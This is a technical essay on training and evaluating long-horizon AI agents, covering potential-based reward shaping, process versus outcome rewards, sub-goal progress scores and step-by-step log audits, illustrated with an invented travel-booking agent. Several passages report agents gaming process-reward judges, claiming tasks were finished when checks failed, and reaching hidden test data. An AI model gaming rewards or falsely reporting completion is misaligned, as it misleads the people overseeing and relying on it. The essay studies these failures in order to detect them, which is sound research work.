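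The developers of the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent used a reward learned from human feedback rather than a hand-written bonus for the ladder. One way to learn such a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. People may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes that they judge only the reward within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by their prospects, the standard method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state world, training on this learned reward again produces an agent that earns −1 per step, even when M is only slightly above 1 (for small ε).

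### Bonuses that cancel out

Developers can reward progress without giving the agent a reason to go around in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed a method called *potential-based reward shaping*. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

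F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If the progress score is the potential and γ is 1, the bonus is the change in progress. Booking a flight adds 1/3 to the reward, cancelling it subtracts 1/3, and booking another adds 1/3 again, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly cancelling and rebooking. The same holds for any loop, because the changes in potential add up to zero when the agent returns to where it started.

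With discounting, the bonuses from the first two steps add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state drops out. Over an endless run, every term drops out except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

This also fixes the three-state example. The intermediate state gets a potential of 2 and the other states get a potential of 0, again with γ = 1. The agent receives a bonus of 2 on entering the intermediate state, which outweighs the penalty of 1. If it stays, it receives no further bonus and keeps losing 1 per step. It loses the 2 when it moves on to the goal, so the total reward for a full round is still 19.

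*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these bonuses has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore acts as a first guess. A good guess speeds up learning, and later experience can correct a bad one.

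The guarantee has limits that matter for harmful sub-goals. Both flights raise the progress score by 1/3, so only the outcome reward can steer the agent towards the cheaper one. If the outcome reward ignores the budget, shaping won't correct that. Shaping also doesn't change which policy is best, but training may never produce that policy.

The developer also has to treat the end of every run as a state with a potential of zero, which cancels the progress bonus. Otherwise, training can favor an agent that succeeds less often. Suppose a patient agent books only if the whole trip fits the budget. It succeeds half the time and otherwise books nothing. A hasty agent always books all three items and stays within budget 30% of the time. If both keep their progress bonuses when the run ends, the patient agent's average reward is 0.5 for success plus 0.5 in bonuses, or 1.0. The hasty agent's is 0.3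 plus 1, or 1.3. Canceling the bonuses reduces these averages to 0.5 and 0.3.

The argument also assumes that training credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Some methods credit a step only with its own process reward. Under these methods, booking the $620 flight earns +1/3 and cancelling it later earns −1/3, so training encourages the purchase and discourages the correction.

Developers can instead use the advantage as the process reward. Marklund and colleagues discuss earlier work showing that the best policies remain the best if the reward is the exact advantage under optimal play, whereas rewarding the value itself can trap the agent. But in that work, agents trained on an approximation of the advantage did poorly, and an approximation is usually all that developers of language-model agents have.

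### Training agents to edit trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested process rewards on agents that edit film trailers. They built four kinds of task from 49 films: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions (*Fine Cut*). They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

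The outcome reward scored the finished edit from 0 to 1. For the process reward, a separate language model scored each turn (one response from the agent, which can include several tool calls). A turn scored +1 for useful new information or a real improvement to the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or pointless repetition. In training, each turn received the outcome credit for the whole run plus its own weighted process credit.

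One agent received only the outcome reward during training. A second had a process-reward weight of 0.5 throughout its 50 training updates. For a third, the weight was 0.5 until update 20, then fell to zero by update 30. The table shows their results on the test tasks, averaged over four attempts per task.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Runs cut off by a limit | Tool calls per run |
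|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Fixed process-reward weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Decaying process-reward weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more images and reasoned longer, which raised its process reward, but it often ran out of turns or context before delivering a result. It scored 0.482 at choosing shots, compared with 0.657 for the untrained model and the 0.478 that an agent would have scored by picking every shot.

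The scoring rules may help explain this. Looking at another shot could earn +1 for new information, while saving a file counted as routine work and earned nothing. The agent was penalized for repetition only if it ran exactly the same command and got matching results three turns in a row, so it could keep gathering evidence with little risk. Each extra look used up part of a limited budget, much as the research agent in the previous section used 55 tool calls on one company. The results describe whole runs, though, so they do not show which individual steps were reversals.

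On Fine Cut, process rewards helped even with the fixed weight, and the decaying weight improved on outcome-only training by 45%. Fine Cut tasks were the longest, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the other kinds of task. The fixed-weight agent took 70 to 85 turns on every kind of task, which was typical for Fine Cut but more than five times what the untrained model needed to put shots in order.

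The judge also rated the untrained model's turns worse on Fine Cut than on the other tasks. It rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with at least 43% good and no more than about 12% bad on each of the other tasks. An outcome reward gives every turn in a run the same credit, so a model may learn less from it when a run mixes good and bad turns. This explanation is plausible, but the model that rated the turns also supplied the process reward, so the ratings are not independent evidence.

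The study has one training run per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The decaying-weight agent also started from a copy of the fixed-weight agent at update 20, and Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Their results suggest that removing the process reward in time helps, but not that a developer could pick the right moment in advance.

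### Is partial credit worth the risk?

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) also found that a process reward can help if it fades during training. The researchers trained agents to operate phones and used a language model to extract *milestones*, such as clicking a search button, from successful runs. In later successful runs, only steps that reached a milestone earned a bonus. In failed runs, every step earned a reward equal to the share of milestones that the run had reached, plus a bonus if the step itself reached one.

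On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with milestone rewards succeeded 44.0% of the time. The same model succeeded 39.7% of the time after outcome-only training, 36.2% after training with an ordinary process reward, and 32.8% without training. On the hardest tasks, outcome-only training reduced success from 14.3% to 9.5%, while milestone rewards raised it to 19.0%. But the results on the hardest tasks are weak evidence, because these percentages match three, two and four successes in 21 tasks.

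Giving credit to failed runs could encourage a reversal. A travel agent that books a flight, a hotel and a pass for $1,070 might reach every milestone and earn nearly the full bonus even though the run fails. The fading weight limits how long the agent can benefit from this.

Pu and colleagues argue that developers can train agents without partial credit. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps, and rewarded it only when its work passed every test. They ran more attempts at each task to get enough successes to learn from, and penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The agent completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set, and reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026.

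This shows that an agent can learn long tasks from outcome rewards alone, but not that a process reward would have made the agent worse, because the other agents on the leaderboard used different models and software. More attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 32 runs has only a 28% chance of containing a success, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 160 runs.

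Some developers keep process rewards but restrict what they can do. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how, when a judge looks for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent can satisfy it by running the same test over and over. It therefore adds automatic checks for such behaviour. These checks can lower a step's reward but never raise it, so the agent cannot earn reward by gaming them.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, lets only the outcome reward decide whether a run counts as a success. Process feedback can adjust the credit for steps in successful runs, but it can't soften the penalty for a failed one. This removes the incentive to complete sub-goals in a run that fails. The method is less useful when a run succeeds despite a reversal. If the travel agent buys the $620 flight and then finds a discount, the purchase keeps its credit unless the feedback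 flags it, which is hard to do because a valid purchase doesn't look like an error.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning sign is a process reward that rises while the outcome reward falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a substitute reward often tracks real quality early in training but diverges from it as optimization gets stronger. Developers should plot the two rewards separately, because a rise in one can hide a fall in the other in their sum. Both are noisy, so it helps to average each over several updates, as Zhao and colleagues did. A flat outcome reward is more ambiguous than a falling one, because the agent may be learning skills that will raise the reward later.

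This comparison is only as reliable as the outcome reward. If that reward doesn't check the budget, both curves can rise while the agent learns to buy $620 flights. Using different judges for the two rewards is also safer, because one judge's blind spots then don't affect both. Zhao and colleagues used different models for this reason.

Developers should also count unfinished runs, which requires no judge. The fixed-weight agent left 44.1% of its runs unfinished, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent. Run length gives a similar signal during training. Over the last ten updates, the fixed-weight agent averaged 80.5 turns per run and an outcome reward of 0.257, while the outcome-only agent averaged 43.8 turns and 0.356. Harder tasks also produce longer runs, so developers should compare versions of the agent on the same tasks.

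A rise in tool calls is weaker evidence of a problem by itself. The fixed-weight agent made three times as many calls as the outcome-only agent, but the decaying-weight agent made nearly twice as many as the outcome-only agent and scored highest. More calls are a reason for concern when the agent also finishes less often or its results get worse.

Checking which tools the agent uses can also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof-of-Use* that a research agent relied on a narrower set of tools as training went on. They measured this with entropy, which is highest when an agent uses all its tools equally and zero when it uses only one. They also describe agents that call a search tool but ignore what it returns. A developer can test for this by meaningfully changing the search results and seeing whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes.

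A developer can find the harmful steps, which none of these measurements identifies, by comparing the step logs of two copies of the model run on the same tasks, one saved before the two reward curves separated and one saved after.

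## Defining final success and sub-goal checks before the run

To find a step that made success less likely, an investigator needs a definition of success, preferably written before the run. An investigator who writes it afterwards may be tempted to fit it to what the agent did, for example by deciding that $1,070 is close enough to $1,000.

The definition of final success needs a test of the end state and a list of limits that must hold throughout the run. To see where a run went wrong, the investigator also needs sub-goal tests that the software repeats after every step, and a running record of each shared budget.

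### Checks for the travel agent

For the travel-booking agent, the checks could look like this:

- End state: the sellers' records show a valid flight, a room for the conference nights and a pass, all in the traveller's name, and charges minus refunds come to at most $1,000.
- Throughout: the agent buys nothing the traveller did not ask for, and gives the traveller's card details only to the sellers.
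- After every step: does a valid flight booking exist now? A room? A pass?
- After every step: how much money is left, and what is the lowest known price of everything still to buy?

The end-state test should use the sellers' records because an agent's claim to have finished is poor evidence. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. Whenever an agent claimed to be done, the software tested the result and sent the agent back to work if the result failed. Of these claims, 92% came from runs that never passed.

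The limits need their own checks because a test of the finished product may not detect a breach. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the desktop test, includes separate checks for harmful side effects on some tasks. One agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk.

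The traveller should also decide in advance whether the budget applies only at the end or throughout the run. With refundable tickets, an agent could briefly hold two flights, go over $1,000 and then cancel one. Some travellers would be unaffected, but others could have their card declined.

The *slack* is the money left minus the lowest known price of the remaining items, or how much the agent can still waste. The table shows how it changes during the run with the expensive flight.

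| After this step | Progress score | Money left | Lowest known price of the rest | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0/3 | $1,000 | $930 | +$70 |
| Buy the $620 flight | 1/3 | $380 | $450 | −$70 |
| Pay $300 for the room | 2/3 | $80 | $150 | −$70 |

When the agent makes the harmful purchase, the slack drops by $140 and the progress score rises. With the $480 flight, the slack would have stayed at +$70 through all three bookings.

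Slack does not capture every drop in the chance of success. Paying the expected $300 for the room leaves slack unchanged, but it removes the last realistic chance of a hotel discount, so the probability of success falls from 0.20 to 0. To catch this, the record should also list which purchases are refundable and which remaining prices might still come down.

Slack can also fall without the agent making a mistake. If the agent holds the $480 flight and learns from a search that the hotel now costs $450, its slack drops from +$70 to −$80. The record should therefore separate changes caused by spending from changes caused by new prices. Buying the $620 flight instead of the cheapest one available lowered slack by $140, all of it due to spending.

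The same subtraction works for other budgets. The research agent that had 100 tool calls for three companies, each needing at least 25, started with 25 calls of slack. After it spent 55 calls on one company, its slack was −5.

### Two-thirds of a trip

Suppose the run in the table ends there. The traveller has a flight and a room, $920 in nonrefundable charges, and not enough money for the pass. The progress score is 2/3. A run that bought nothing would score 0/3 but leave the traveller with $1,000, which is enough to book the whole trip.

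If the traveller only wanted to attend the conference, the higher-scoring run did more harm. But a traveller who would gladly add $70 for the pass is better off with the flight and room than with nothing. The checks can't show which case applies, so whoever sets the task should state beforehand what a partial result is worth. A simple remedy is to report the unrecoverable spending next to the score, such as 2/3 with $920 lost and 0/3 with nothing lost.

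A pass mark on partial progress makes the problem worse. Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for testing agents, has a language model estimate the fraction of the user's goal that the agent achieved, and passes any run that scores at least 0.5. If the model gives the three bookings equal weight, the trip without a pass would meet that threshold. The documentation recommends using the evaluator alongside a separate test of full success. Partial credit makes sense in the documentation's example, where an agent books a flight but can't send the confirmation email and scores 0.8, because the user still has a usable ticket.

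### What common scores reveal

A success-or-failure score gives both failed trips 0, so the $620 flight earns no credit as progress. But the score can't identify which step caused the failure, and if a discount lets the trip succeed despite the bad purchase, the run scores 1 and the mistake doesn't show up in the score.

Developers introduced finer scores because early agents failed so often that success rates barely separated them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, labelled sub-goals by hand for tasks in nine environments. For "put a clean egg in the microwave", the sub-goals were to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. When progress consists of K separate sub-goals, their *progress rate* at step t is

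r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ_k f(s_i, g_k),

where f is 1 if state s_i satisfies sub-goal g_k and 0 otherwise. This is the largest share of sub-goals that held at the same time at any point so far, so it can't fall. If the travel agent books a flight, cancels it and then books a room, the progress rate stays at 1/3, while the *OSWorld-Pro* score, which counts every sub-goal ever completed, rises to 2/3.

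Recording both the peak and the current score shows how much work an agent has undone. Li and colleagues scored each run every 30 minutes and found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most were games or puzzles, where later actions can damage the state or overwrite useful output. Improvement was much more common, with 267 of 693 runs gaining more than 0.05 after the 30-minute mark. Periodic scoring misses damage that an agent repairs between two checks, which is a reason to test after every step where practical.

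*Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) describes a progress score for robots that removes credit for an earlier achievement when a later action undoes it. For an unfinished sub-task, a model also identifies the actions still needed, including any to repair damage.

But a falling score is a sign of undone work, and a reversal raises the score. The run with the $620 flight goes from 0/3 to 1/3 to 2/3 and stays there, so its peak and final scores are equal. Cancelling the flight for a $50 fee would lower the score, even though it would make the cheap plan possible again. An investigator who searches only for drops would flag this cancellation but miss the mistake of booking the flight.

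*OSWorld 2.0* scores the final state against checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task and no required order. An agent can take any valid route, but it loses credit for work it has undone by the end. The score depends heavily on what counts as a checkpoint. If the travel task had four equal checkpoints, one for each booking and one for staying within $1,000, the trip without a pass would score 3/4, and an agent that did nothing would score 1/4 for not overspending. Limits like this work better as conditions for success than as a source of points.

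Another approach is to write each sub-goal as a sentence and have a language model judge whether the agent met it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) calls these sentences *grading notes*, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The judge reads the log several times for each note, and the majority verdict counts. Developers don't have to write separate software for every test, but the judge can only use what the log contains.

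Chong and colleagues also measure speed. One measure is the area under the curve of progress against conversational turns, which rewards early progress. They suggest progress per turn for tasks where the order doesn't matter, such as booking a plane and a hotel. Both measures assume that an agent can't undo a completed sub-goal.

With a fixed budget, an agent that fails the task can score higher on both speed measures than one that completes it. Suppose a hasty agent books the $620 flight in turn 1 and the room in turn 2, then gets stuck until turn 5. A careful agent compares prices for two turns and then makes one booking per turn, finishing within budget in turn 5. By the paper's definitions, the hasty agent gets an area of 2.67 and progress per turn of 0.33, while the careful agent gets 1.5 and 0.20. The careful agent does better on measures that ignore speed, because its final progress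 is 3/3 against 2/3 and only it completes the task. Chong and colleagues also report final progress and full success, so a reader can check the speed measures against those.

A grader could catch the purchase if the grading notes prohibited it. Chong and colleagues took some of their tasks from ToolSandbox, a test that includes both *milestones* (events that must happen) and *minefields* (events that must not). They used only the milestones. For the travel agent, a minefield might be paying more than $550 for a non-refundable flight before securing a discount, since that would leave too little for the room and the pass.

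If success requires following rules as well as getting a correct result, the rules likewise catch only reversals that break them. "Never spend more than $1,000" doesn't catch the $620 flight, because the agent has spent only $620 when it makes the mistake. To catch this mistake, the rule has to include what the rest of the task will cost.

The table applies these scores to the two failed runs.

| Score | Flight and room, no pass | Nothing bought | Exposes the $620 purchase? |
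|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0 | 0 | No |
| Peak progress | 2/3 | 0 | No |
| Current progress | 2/3 | 0 | No, but shows undone work |
| Final checkpoints, including one for the budget | 3/4 | 1/4 | No |
| Grading notes for the three bookings | 2/3 | 0 | Only if another note forbids it |
| Success with rules | 0 | 0 | Only if a rule forbids it |
| Current progress with slack | 2/3, −$70 | 0, +$70 | Yes, when it happens |

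### Partial and full completion on the same runs

Several current tests report both partial credit and full completion, and the two are far apart. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If task i has a score s_i between 0 and 1, partial completion is the average of the scores, and full completion is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1. From these two figures one can work out the average score on the unfinished tasks:

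(partial − full) / (1 − full).

The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports similar figures for a later model, Qwen-CUA-Max. The table also includes GPT-5.5, from *OSWorld 2.0*, and GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in Li and colleagues' test.

| Test | Model | Full | Partial | Gap (points) | Average score on unfinished tasks |
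|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 34.2 | 43% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 36.5 | 42% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 32.1 | 41% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.9% | 69% | 26 | 46% |

Hu and colleagues cite more recent OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard figures of 44.3% and 77.7%. The gap between them is 33.4 points, almost the same as for Claude Opus 4.8. But if both figures belong to one agent, its average score on unfinished tasks was about 60%, so a constant gap can hide a large improvement. Results from different papers may also not be directly comparable, because not all papers use the same tasks. *RSIAgent*, for example, used 82 of the 108.

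The gap between the pass-or-fail score and the partial score was even wider on 30 tasks in which Li and colleagues' agents had to work out how a scientific or engineering program behaved and write a replacement. The agents saw six examples, and the software tested the replacement on three hidden ones. Averaged over all models, the pass-or-fail score was 0.221 and the partial score was 0.653.

Models also differ in how often they turn partial progress into completed tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned about five points (10%) more partial credit than GPT-5.5 but completed over 50% more tasks. It also wrote about six times as many tokens per task. *OSWorld 2.0* nevertheless concludes that extra computation mostly raises partial credit, and it treats finishing tasks as a strength of the Claude models themselves. None of the models whose results it breaks down by task length completed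 any task that would take a skilled person more than 163 minutes.

Li and colleagues attribute many failures to unfinished work, because average scores on unsolved tasks kept rising after the first hour. This explanation is probably right for most of the failures, since agents often ran out of time. But scores can also rise during a run heading into a dead end, as the travel agent's does, so rising scores don't rule out reversals.

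### Multiplying the stages

Sub-goal checks can also help to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes. Phuong and colleagues proposed the *milestone method* in 2024 for testing whether agents have dangerous capabilities. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from each one in turn, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the results:

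P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

If an agent gets through three stages 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, multiplying those rates gives an estimated 0.1% chance of completing the whole task. It would take about 1,000 runs of the whole task to see one success, while a few dozen runs of each stage can give a rough estimate.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that models completed often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. Most came from GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. They ran each whole task and each of its stages 100 times, using GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks. The true success rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task when a run counted as a success only if the agent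 submitted every milestone correctly and in order. It lay outside on seven tasks when only the final answer counted, and the method consistently underestimated it.

The estimate is too low because the milestones describe only one route. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time by the expected route and 20% of the time by another, its success rate is 50%, but the method estimates 30%. Agents can complete milestones in a different order or find an approach that the evaluator didn't think of. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks where each stage depended on the one before, so the bias is likely to be larger for open-ended work such as debugging a big program. For a dangerous capability, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating it.

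Reversals can instead make the estimate too high. To test a later stage, the evaluator must start the agent with the earlier milestones complete. The starting state can come from a model solution written by a person, or it can be one the agent reached itself. The travel agent always manages to book a flight, so its first stage has a success probability of 1. Starting from a model solution with the $480 flight, it completes the trip 90% of the time, so the estimate is 0.90. Its real success probability is 0.69, because it buys the $620 flight 30% of the time.

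Starting from flights that the agent booked itself gives the correct figure, because it includes both flights in the right proportions. The agent loses the difference of 0.21 by sometimes completing the milestone badly. An evaluator with both estimates can therefore use the difference as a warning that a milestone check accepts harmful results, provided that the agent doesn't find a person's work easier or harder to continue than its own.

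Later work has addressed parts of the problem. Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing *weighted ensemble sampling*, a method developed for physical simulations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to estimate how often a model gives a rare kind of response. The program starts many responses, pauses them partway, and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups and drops some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

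Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and 10 of them look promising. The program could continue with 50 copies drawn from the promising group, each weighted 0.002, and 50 from the rest, each weighted 0.018. If five of the promising copies produce the event and no others do, the event's estimated probability is 5 × 0.002 = 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the responses, although a bad grouping makes it noisier. This is an advantage over the milestone method, because a misleading progress score would waste runs without biasing the result. But they tested single responses to a prompt. To apply the method to an agent, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's whole environment part-way through a task, which is possible in a simulation but not on a live booking site.

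Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what an evaluator can conclude when the agent fails every stage test but will later get many attempts. The answer depends on what a failure erases. With k milestones, a small chance p of passing each one and B attempts at single milestones, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start
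- (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

Suppose an agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all its progress, then under the paper's assumptions the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

Their analysis still assumes that an agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, the assumption that caused the bias in 2024. It also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

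### When the final check is wrong

All these methods compare steps by the final outcome of the run, so a faulty final check can make a helpful step look harmful or a harmful one look helpful.

Suppose the check wrongly fails a share a of successful runs and wrongly passes a share b of failed ones. An action with a true value of Q then has a measured value of

(1 − a)Q + b(1 − Q).

If a and b are the same whatever the agent does, every advantage is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With both at 10%, the advantage of buying the $620 flight goes from −0.49 to about −0.39. The sign is still correct, but the investigator needs more runs to detect the effect.

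The serious errors depend on which route the agent takes. Suppose the check can't read confirmations from the airline that sells the $480 flight, so it fails every trip that uses it. The measured value of the cheap flight is then 0, and V before the purchase is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. The cheap flight gets an advantage of −0.06 and the expensive one gets +0.14, so buying the cheap flight becomes a false reversal. A check that omits the budget hides the real reversal, because an agent that buys the $620 flight can still make all three bookings and pass.

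*OSWorld 2.0* looked for checks that pass wrong results and checks that fail correct ones. In one example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the check looks only at the places along the way, so an agent could get credit for a driving route. A rigid check can also fail a correct result over a harmless difference in formatting. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, two people completed the task independently, and several leading models attempted it. The developers revised or removed tasks when these sources disagreed. They also limited the share of the score that depends on a language model's judgement to 11.53% overall and at most half for any one task.

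Evaluators sometimes disagree about what should count as success. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents extracted an application's hidden data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Someone who only wants the finished document may accept these methods, while someone testing whether an agent can operate the software may not. The two would report different success rates from the same logs and could disagree about which step was harmful. If the rule is debatable, it is best to set it in advance and report the results both with and without the disputed runs.

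Li and colleagues found that when checks are repeated during a run, files left over from an earlier check, or hidden test data that the agent could reach, could distort later scores. They separated the checking software from the agent, cleared its files before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had accessed the tests. A check can also alter the task, for instance if looking up a room places a temporary hold on it. Checks should therefore only read the task's state, or run on a copy of it.

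It is cheap to test a check before any agent runs. Li and colleagues required a reference solution to get full marks on every hidden case. For the travel task, the investigator can write a few end states by hand and confirm that the check gives the right verdict on each:

- The $480 flight, the room and the pass for $930 should pass.
- The $620 flight with a room discounted to $230 and the pass comes to exactly $1,000 and should pass.
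- All three bookings for $1,070 should fail.
- All three bookings for $930, with the flight later cancelled, should fail.
- A message that the trip is complete, with the payment for the pass still pending, should fail.

If a run later exposes an error in the check, the investigator should correct it and rescore every run, including those that seemed fine.

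## Reading the log step by step

Sub-goal checks and a running budget let an investigator see when a run's progress and slack moved in opposite directions. To find the action responsible and what the agent could have done instead, the investigator has to read the log.

### What the log needs to contain

Many logs keep only the messages that the agent wrote. For an audit, the software should save the following at every step:

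- everything in the model's context when it chose the action
- the full tool call, with its arguments, and the full result, including any error
- the state that the action could change, before and after
- the results of the sub-goal checks and what remains of each shared budget
- the sub-goal that the agent named, if it named one (whether to believe it is a separate matter)
- a saved copy of the environment, with the model's version and settings, so that someone can restart the task from that point.

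In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what a reader loses without the agent's inputs. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model search each log for the step where the run went wrong. The model found the right step 30% of the time with the full log, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when the description of the system was also removed. They also reviewed an older collection of 184 failed runs that kept only the agents' outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. In the travel example, a reader who sees only "Booked the $620 flight" can't tell whether the $480 fare was ever on the agent's screen.

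*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which log fields matter most. It used artificial workflows in which a system had to update one record, such as an order. In the faulty runs, one component selected a valid reference to the wrong record, and the mistake took effect only some steps later. Five recent language models read the logs. With all fields visible, they named the step where the error entered between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. With three reduced formats, two of them based on common logging standards, the models still detected almost every failure but named the right step at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always chose the step that updated the wrong record, where the earlier mistake became visible.

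Hiding only the selected reference reduced every model's accuracy to zero. The equivalent for the travel agent would be a log that records "flight booked: success" without the fare. Hiding the tool inputs and state changes didn't lower accuracy for four of the five models. That result probably doesn't extend to budgets, because the state changes in these workflows mostly showed the symptom, whereas overspending first appears in the balance after each purchase. The high scores don't extend to ordinary logs either, because each faulty run had one planted error. On Chen and colleagues' natural failures, the same five models found the right step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, even with full contents.

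The record of the state can be short. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave its annotators a list of the differences in the database for each run, and they traced each discrepancy to its cause. Such a list also shows changes that the agent never mentioned. If the log contains private details, the software should mask only those. When Zhu and Pu replaced all the contents with a redaction mark, the models could no longer find the origin of the error.

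### Working back from the failure

Here is a short invented log of the travel-booking agent's run. The slack is unknown until the agent has seen all three prices.

| Step | Action | Result | Progress score | Money left | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the conference pass | $150 | 0/3 | $1,000 | Unknown |
| 2 | Search for rooms | Cheapest is $300, non-refundable | 0/3 | $1,000 | Unknown |
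| 3 | Search for flights | $620, non-refundable; $480 | 0/3 | $1,000 | +$70 |
| 4 | Buy the $620 flight | Confirmed | 1/3 | $380 | −$70 |
| 5 | Pay $300 for the room | Confirmed | 2/3 | $80 | −$70 |
| 6 | Try to buy the pass | Refused, not enough money | 2/3 | $80 | −$70 |
| 7 | Report to the traveller | "Flight and room booked, pass unavailable" | 2/3 | $80 | −$70 |

An investigator can work through it in this order:

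1. *Mark where each sub-goal was met or undone.* The agent met the flight sub-goal at step 4 and the room sub-goal at step 5. It never got the pass, and it undid nothing.
2. *Trace which later steps used each result.* The purchase at step 4 used the fares from step 3, and the payment at step 5 used the room price from step 2. Steps 5 and 6 also depended on the money that step 4 left behind. This link is easy to miss, because buying a pass doesn't use any information about the flight.
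3. *Work back from the failure.* The agent couldn't buy the pass because it had $80 and needed $150. It had spent $300 on the room, which was the lowest known price, and $620 on the flight, which was $140 more than necessary.
4. *List the suspect steps.* These are steps 4 and 5. Step 6 is the only one with an error, but no purchase of a $150 pass could have succeeded with $80.
5. *State what the agent could have done instead.* At step 4 it could have bought the $480 flight, for a total of $930. At step 5 it could have asked for a discount of at least $70 before paying. The alternative has to be something the agent knew about or could have found out at the time. If there isn't one, the step comes off the list.

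The order matters because a reader who starts at the top and judges each step separately will probably approve step 4, where the agent booked a valid flight. The last item protects against the opposite mistake of blaming the agent for something that only became clear later. If step 3 had shown only the $620 fare because the agent had filtered for morning flights, the mistake would probably be in the search.

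*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an automated method for finding errors in logs, labels pairs of steps in a way that also helps with the second item. Each label records whether the later step builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, introduces a new error, or is unrelated to it. An early mistake can then come off the list if the agent later corrected it or if nothing used its result.

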